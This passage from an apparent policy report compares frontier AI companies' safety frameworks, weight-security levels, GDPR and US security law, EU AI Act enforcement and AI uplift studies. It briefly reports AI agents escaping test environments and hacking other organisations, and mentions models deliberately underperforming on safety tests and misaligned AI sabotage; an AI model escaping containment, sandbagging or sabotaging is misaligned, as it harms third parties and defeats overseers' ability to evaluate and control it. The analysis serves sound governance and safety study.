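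The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. The company may have reviewed the old standard closely and found it too strict, or it may have been unable to meet it. Outsiders can't tell which. A company that changes a requirement just before it takes effect would be more convincing if someone independent had approved the change.

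Anthropic considers ASL-3 one of its policy's successes. The company built better classifiers to meet the requirement, and it could put the safeguards in place without help from competitors or governments. It applied them as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

### Version 3 replaces controls with arguments

Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing RAND's judgment that SL5 was out of reach. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards and removes the promise that had implied a pause if risks became unacceptable.

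Anthropic no longer lists controls for future capabilities. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks for a "strong argument" that a particular kind of harm won't happen. It publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes eight claims about misaligned AI, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered the right threats. Critics can challenge any of these claims, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It thinks independent bodies should eventually judge such arguments.

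Williams and Freund say their first reaction to the new version of Anthropic's policy was "rather negative", mainly because of the pause, but that they became more positive on closer reading. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first applied only to an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

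They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. A company has a strong reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if the admission may force it to stop work. Removing that penalty should make the company more candid, but its admissions would also have fewer consequences.

### What the current policy asks for

Version 3.4 has been in force since July 2026. It has four thresholds:

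| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of weapon:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
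| **Novel weapons:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed through jailbreaks or stolen weights; security roughly at SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in important roles:** the model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Show that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
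| **Automated research:** AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams | Run ambitious security research projects; log all critical AI development; test models for bad behaviour; publish externally reviewed reports | Protect against top states, with security roughly at SL4; restrict insiders, up to the chief executive; show that the AI has no dangerous goals |

SL4 appears as a recommendation in two rows, but Anthropic does not promise to reach it in either case. For novel weapons, it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers, but no particular level of security.

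It also recommends that security match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two companies or countries both followed such a regime, neither would have to treat the other as a threat to its model weights. This resembles a design basis threat, which also changes when the likely attackers change.

Anthropic did not require its ASL-3 safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, but the last row shows that it thinks the industry should restrict even its most trusted staff once AI can automate research. The two positions are consistent because an employee with a model that powerful could do much more harm alone. But companies need a long time to build controls over their own chief executives, so they would have to start well before they reach the threshold.

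The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes models the equivalent of nine times larger, a doubled year would make them the equivalent of about 81 times larger (9 × 9). The doubling must also look likely to lead to even faster progress. Even large gains from AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

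According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic says companies in that position should have roughly SL4 security, but one commentator estimated earlier that year that frontier developers had roughly SL3.

The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has also changed. In February, it covered models that significantly helped expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May, it has included weapons comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. The new threshold requires less harm but probably more ability, so a model could meet either version without meeting the other.

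### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI compare

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four separate thresholds | "Tracked" levels for significant risks, "critical" levels for severe ones | High and Critical |
| Subjects | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
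| Security for weights | ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry for two thresholds | A recommended level for each critical capability, or security that the company otherwise judges adequate | One standard for High; none yet for Critical |
| Further development of a dangerous model | Must wait only in certain competitive situations | Requires acceptable security for the weights | Must stop at Critical until OpenAI has set a standard |

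Google DeepMind follows RAND most closely in recommending a level of weight security for each critical capability. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced these recommendations to show where it most needed to prevent theft. Version 3.1 of its framework added a stricter "Security Level 2+" and the tracked levels, which should catch dangers earlier. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, both are improvements, but the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

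Google DeepMind can accept security below the recommended levels if that security matches what other developers give similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It says that proportionality is central to these decisions and that they involve some subjective analysis.

OpenAI has the clearest rule for stopping development. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. The 1985 table for military computers had a similar gap, marked with asterisks. The question of which safeguards would be adequate became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not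 rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model.

OpenAI also removed its two lower levels, Low and Medium. They had little practical effect, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The current policy does not distinguish a model that just misses High from a harmless one.

The companies' thresholds for AI research differ greatly. Anthropic's is met when the pace of progress doubles. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either progress at five times its 2024 pace, sustained for several months, or an AI research scientist better than any human. A company whose pace of progress tripled might have to apply the strongest measures under Anthropic's policy but could continue development under OpenAI's.

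Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. A model that could break into well-defended systems but was weak in biology might reach OpenAI's High threshold without crossing any of Anthropic's. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations only as a subject under assessment, and that the company did not explain why it removed them.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet several conditions, one of which is that it can measure them. This condition is sensible for a system that depends on tests, but it leaves out severe dangers that are hard to test for. OpenAI studies some of these separately, including whether a model can deliberately do badly on safety tests.

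### Who checks the companies

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Anthropic was already trying out such reviews in February 2026, before any of its models required one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August 2026 report and other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

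Reviewers who see private data and publish their disagreements provide much better assurance than a company's own statement, but most of the system still lacks such review. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its public safety goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

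They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. These would demand little of the company, and an outsider could easily check them.

### Would one careful company lower the total risk?

Anthropic defends version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind makes the milder claim that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant companies adopt them.

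The argument is strongest for misuse. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each model helps half the people who try to use it for an attack. If one company cuts that share to 5%, attackers can go to the other three, and the total risk hardly changes. This would be what NIST calls threat shifting, but across a whole industry. If all four companies do the same, each model helps only 5% of the people who try to use it for an attack.

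Accidents differ from attacks because no attacker chooses where they happen. If each of four companies has an independent 2% chance a year of catastrophically losing control of a model, the combined chance is 7.8%. A company that reduces its own chance to 0.5% lowers the total to 6.4%, even if the others change nothing. The collective-action argument, that one company's safeguards achieve little unless others match them, is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against misaligned AI.

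A company's safeguards have their full effect on total risk when its model can do something no other model can, because an attacker or thief can't get the same ability elsewhere. Leading companies have the most capable models at least some of the time, so the argument that attackers could use another model instead often does not apply to the models that most need protection.

Anthropic argues that a pause could make the world less safe. In the accident example, if one company stopped, the combined chance of an accident would fall from 7.8% to 5.9%. The pause would do net harm only if losing that company's research and influence raised the chance at each of the other three from 2% to more than about 2.7%. That is possible, but nobody has measured how much one developer's presence reduces the risk from the others.

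Anthropic's chief executive thinks the company has considerable influence on other AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

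If Anthropic has this much influence, its argument for version 3 is weaker. Strict safeguards at one company would also lower the risk from competitors that copy them, and looser ones could raise it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also think a pause could have credibly signaled danger and might have persuaded others to act.

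Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes act alone. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's stock-market filing as meaning that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

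### When competitors set the standard

Anthropic's policy requires it to delay its most capable models, those that cross the threshold for automated research, in only two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
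| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most worrying case, a competitor with an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but it does not promise one. The promise in the second row requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

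Critics can reply that an AI company that adjusts its security to its competitors' is no longer basing it on the threat. A foreign intelligence service does not become less skilled because another AI company has weak security. The DOE officials who spoke of a "funding basis threat" made a similar complaint.

Standards that refer to competitors can also leave every company at its current level of security. Suppose three companies all have SL3 security and the threat requires SL4. Under a rule like Google DeepMind's, each can call its own security adequate because it matches the other two, and none has to improve. The same rule would keep all three at SL4 if they were already there, so the result depends on where they start. Williams and Freund similarly point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them, while version 3 starts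 with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Companies can reasonably take competitors' security into account, because a theft adds less harm if the thief could easily get a similar model elsewhere. But if four companies have equally capable and equally unguarded models, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the danger. All four can then release their models, even though together they create the whole risk.

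Anthropic has partly addressed this. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge significant risk even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and the oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic's description of the risk still depends on the threat, even if competition affects the company's response. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would have anything like the effect of a pause.

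They also argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, because only a rule that binds every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for such a law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

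## Laws that require security in proportion to risk

A company can change its own safety policy, as Anthropic has done eight times, but not the law. Legislators can list the controls required for each tier of system, or they can require "appropriate" security and let regulators and courts decide whether an organisation provided it. The EU mostly chose the second approach for personal data in 2016. Laws on frontier AI take a similar approach, though the penalties for noncompliance differ enormously.

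### A duty with no fixed list of controls

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers organisations as different as a village dentist and a global bank. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". An organisation has to take into account:

- the state of the art;
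- the cost of the measures;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of what it does with the data;
- how likely and how severe the harm to people could be.

The article mentions a few measures, such as encryption and regular testing, but only "as appropriate", so none is compulsory in every case. This wording also allows the expected level of security to rise without an amendment to the law. A text-message code may have been good enough for a small firm in 2016, but a regulator can now ask why the firm never bought security keys.

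Article 32 of the GDPR also requires an organisation to consider harm to the people whose data it holds, so the clinic with three threats has to include its patients' losses, whether or not it would pay for them.

However, unlike Learned Hand's formula, the article gives no rule for weighing cost against risk. The clinic could probably defend a decision to skip the isolated network, which costs 20 times what it saves, but not a decision to skip multi-factor authentication. For measures between those two, the clinic may not know what the law requires until a regulator or a judge decides.

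### What a breach proves

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from them was on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) concerns a woman who sought 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to protect its systems. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR. According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a law journal note, the answer was the first EU judgment specifically on the regulation's security requirements.

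The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. National courts must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. They must examine how the organisation applied its measures and what effect these had in practice, not only what it planned to do.

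The clinic example shows why this is sensible. Suppose 1,000 clinics like it all have multi-factor authentication. Each has a 1% chance a year of losing its database to a gang, so about ten will. Without it, the chance is 5%, so about 50 will lose their data and 950 won't. A court that judged security only by whether a clinic was breached would punish about ten clinics that had the right control in the first case, and clear about 950 that lacked it in the second.

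The Court also put the burden of proof on the organisation. The woman in Sofia had no access to the agency's logs or test results, and the Court reasoned that making victims prove the failure would greatly weaken their right to compensation. An expert's report can help, but national courts may not treat it as always necessary or as enough on its own.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release on the case, adds that an organisation may have to compensate people even when outsiders carried out the attack, unless it proves it was in no way responsible for the damage. That damage can include people's fear that their data will be misused.

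This approach makes assurance a legal matter. A European court following this judgment would look at UnitedHealth's unprotected portal as well as its company-wide rule. But such cases usually reach court only after a breach, and a judge who knows how the attackers got in may find it hard to imagine how the risk looked beforehand.

### Eight American regimes compared

American regulators have more experience with fixed lists but also use standards that don't prescribe a method. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in both. They refer to seven compliance regimes but list eight, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of defence contractor. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from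 government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

The rules for classified information specify in detail how contractors must protect it, and one security manager found them easier to follow for that reason. The payment card industry has 12 detailed requirements, but a shop can use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same objective.

The security regulations for chemical plants set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each plant choose how to achieve them. Suppose a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make it fence off a large part of an open campus, while an outcome standard would let it control the doors of that building.

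Whatever the style of the rules, Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that a working regime needs. They found examples of each going wrong:

| Element | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | The number of health-privacy investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60 | The office had fewer people to handle a sharply rising number of complaints and incidents |
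| Security requirements | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years | Some plants found the standards no longer relevant to them |
| Verification | Defence contractors vouched for their own compliance | Audits in 2019 found missing multi-factor authentication and other gaps |
| Enforcement | The electricity industry could not compel companies to follow its standards | Some did not fully comply, and in 2005 Congress authorised penalties |

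Regulators in these sectors usually give an organisation a plan and a deadline for fixing its problems, and keep fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated failures. The health department also runs a website, often called the "wall of shame", that lists breaches affecting more than 500 people.

Mitch and colleagues want proportionality to guide the whole regime, with requirements that reflect both an organisation's risk and its capacity to comply. These two aims can conflict. A start-up with 40 employees may hold defence secrets that interest a foreign intelligence service as much as those of a large contractor, and it would face equally capable spies. Weaker rules for small firms would give those spies an easier target. Where the US government can't reduce the requirements, it offers small defence contractors free advice and training, which costs taxpayers money but keeps protection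 matched to the threat.

The study has stronger evidence that its four elements get organisations to comply than that they keep attackers out. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach gives the best protection because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies.

### What frontier AI laws ask for

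The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all leave companies much of the choice of security measures. The GDPR appears here for comparison:

| Law | Who sets the level of security | Who checks it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | The organisation, subject to review | National data protection authorities and courts | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus any compensation |
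| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The company chooses a security goal, and the code lists measures | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | The company, in a framework it publishes | The state attorney general, helped by incident reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The company, in a framework it publishes | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

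The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write down a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and it must take account of how capable the company's models are and will become.

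This is close to a design basis threat, except that the company writes it. The code limits that freedom by listing measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption, a register of every place that holds a copy, background checks and outside security reviews. As under the payment card rules, the company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, but a company that signs the code can't leave insiders out of its goal altogether.

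California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can reduce that risk by promising less. The RAISE Act, signed that December, closely follows SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

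The laws also decide which models to cover by how much computing was used to train them. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ needs its stricter rules. Officials can look this number up, as they can the weight of a piece of plutonium, but unlike a gram of plutonium, the same amount of computing may produce a more dangerous model each year. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need a tenth as many in about 27 months. California's threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it covers now.

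The fines differ so much that they create different incentives. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while California's is $1 million, less than half an hour's sales. If better security would cost the company $100 million a year, and going without it carried a one in four chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $150 million in the EU and $250,000 in California. Only the EU fine would justify the spending, and even there the expected fine is probably lower, because regulators are unlikely to impose the maximum.

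Mitch and colleagues outline a stricter option, in which a US agency would inspect developers of high-risk models, send government testers to try to break in, and suspend operations if necessary. They rate this option best for security and worst for burden on industry. Their three milder options are a security requirement for companies that sell AI to the federal government, an industry certificate, and voluntary cooperation. These ratings are judgments, but the ranking is plausible because a company can avoid the milder options by not taking part.

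### The EU begins to enforce its rules

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how companies must give the Commission access to a model, how it appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond before being fined. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model by simple majority vote, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes.

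The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

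On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. If the lawyers are right, the exemption could leave a serious gap, because a thief can steal a model's weights before its release, and the SL5 Task Force expects internal models to become some of the most valuable.

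The AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. This is a small staff compared with those of the companies it oversees, but there are few such companies. By contrast, the American health-privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, so when the government had 60 investigators, each was responsible for over 16,000 organisations.

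### An export order in June 2026

The US government has also used export controls, which usually restrict who may receive a technology. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export-control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Anthropic announced another model in the line, Claude Mythos 5.2, that November.

Withdrawing a model is quick, and it is easy to check because customers either have access or they don't. But it is a poor way to match security to risk. A bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software loses access along with everyone else, and the weights remain on the developer's servers, no better protected than before.

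### Tiers based on expected harm

None of these laws defines how much risk is acceptable. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society on whether risk tiers could set that limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the case for defining tiers by expected harm, as a percentage chance of a given amount of damage. For example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm might not.

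A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but not on how likely anyone is to use it for harm. An estimate of expected harm also includes how many people would try, how skilled they are and how well the safeguards work. A regulator can use it to see how much each safeguard reduces the risk and to add up the risk from several companies. If each of ten companies has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6%. A government that wants to keep the total to 1% would have to hold each company to about 0.1%.

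Because estimates may be wrong, Caputo and colleagues want each tier to have a safety buffer, with larger buffers for more dangerous tiers. Suppose a tier starts at a 1% chance of disaster. If estimates can be three times too low, any model with an estimated chance above 0.33% should go into that tier. If they can be ten times too low, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. The National Bureau of Standards accepted errors of that size for ordinary computer centres in 1979, and estimates for AI disasters are probably much less accurate.

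Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best place to start, since companies already report many of them and minor AI-assisted attacks should appear before major ones. They accept that the numbers may be too uncertain to use for some other dangers, including loss of control over an AI system. In those cases, they suggest comparing the model with written scenarios of harm, and using capability tests only where scenarios don't work either. Numerical tiers are therefore least reliable for some of the worst outcomes, where a government would most want a firm limit.

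The workshop's participants also found no good way to include benefits. A regulator can't easily compare a small chance that a model helps terrorists carry out an attack with a small chance that it helps to cure cancer. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept, because otherwise companies would decide for everyone else.

### Choosing between flexible standards and fixed lists

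A flexible standard can adapt to new threats, but only if someone keeps interpreting it. The chemical plant rules set outcomes, but they still became outdated because the government neglected the guidance. The government can no longer enforce the rules at all because the law behind them expired in 2023.

Fixed lists are easier to check, but the checks can fail too. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some approved tools for scanning payment systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Organisations may also complete the list and assume they are secure.

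The choice between a flexible standard and a list of requirements depends heavily on how many organisations the law covers. Suppose an inspector can properly review 25 security plans a year. Sixty inspectors would need more than 650 years to cover a million health organisations once, so the only practical option there is a list that auditors or software can check. If there were ten frontier developers, a single inspector could review each of them twice a year, so a flexible standard would be feasible.

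It is harder to judge whether a developer's plan would stop an attack by a state, because there is little evidence on such attacks. The company also knows its systems far better than an inspector does, so it can easily defend a weak plan. Rules that require weights to stay in isolated storage, or two people to approve access, don't prove that the weights are safe either, but an inspector can check whether the company follows them.

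Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some measures, such as protecting model weights, whatever they cost. They think companies could have more freedom over other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, if outsiders verify the results. This division is sensible because nobody can recall stolen weights. The required measures would still need regular revision, and a regulator can usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law.

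## When capabilities change faster than controls can be built

Even guidance that a regulator revises every year would be slow for frontier AI. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's strongest line of models went through at least four versions: Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. It takes time to measure a threat, then choose and build a control for it. If the threat changes a lot during that time, the control may be out of date when it is ready.

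### Quick tests and slow trials

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the models pose a low risk. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes manual skill and judgment that written questions don't test. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic decided that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Chemistry experts also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.

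A randomised trial can give better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, where they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks.

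| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Only nine people finished, so the trial cannot measure the size of the effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it does not show that AI gives novices no help.

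Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. When few participants finish, counting intermediate steps is probably the best remedy, because every participant then contributes some information.

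Skilled users might have gained more. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants had it for less than a third of the sessions. Anthropic says stronger models are generally available by the time such studies finish, which it considers a problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It is more useful as a baseline, because a later trial with the same tasks could show how much more AI helps.

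### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has also had trouble deciding what to measure. It added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworked it in April and July 2026. Anthropic admits in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Better tests have not settled whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated research tasks, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. A newer test asks a model to find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't. Scoring above 85% would not prove that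 it can.

Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its staff's experience with a model and on its own pace of progress. On September 1, 2026, it reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of that pace. The same month, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

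These statements can all be true, since progress can speed up without doubling, and Anthropic had said that its indicators lag behind events. But anyone who used the September assessment to decide when to start preparing had less than three months' warning, and the security Anthropic recommends at this threshold takes much longer than that to build.

### Attackers gain from AI too

A control that stays the same protects less as attackers improve. Suppose a login check stops 98% of break-in attempts and a company faces ten attempts a year. The chance of at least one success that year is about 18%. If AI lets the same attackers make 40 attempts, the chance rises to 55%, even though the check still stops 98% of them. To bring the chance back to 18%, the check would have to stop 99.5% of attempts.

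Computing power grew at a steady rate, so cryptographers could plan for this by adding bits to a key in advance. Defenders have no similar forecast for AI. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in its system card, one of which was ExploitGym. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of AI development. According to a comment published with it, ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, show that AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws.

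Such tests can rank models, but a defender can't use them to predict how strong attackers will be in 18 months. A test score is also hard to convert into a number of break-ins, because a real target may have staff watching for intruders.

AI can help attackers even when they use existing methods. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The company considers AI-written exploits a danger, but it is more concerned that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack. This makes scales that sort attackers partly by money and staff less reliable. A criminal gang that uses AI for work that once needed 50 people may belong in a higher class than its size suggests.

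The cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so attackers did not need the stronger Mythos line to cause trouble. The report includes only cases that Anthropic noticed on its own service, so it can't show what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they run themselves.

### What AI does for defenders

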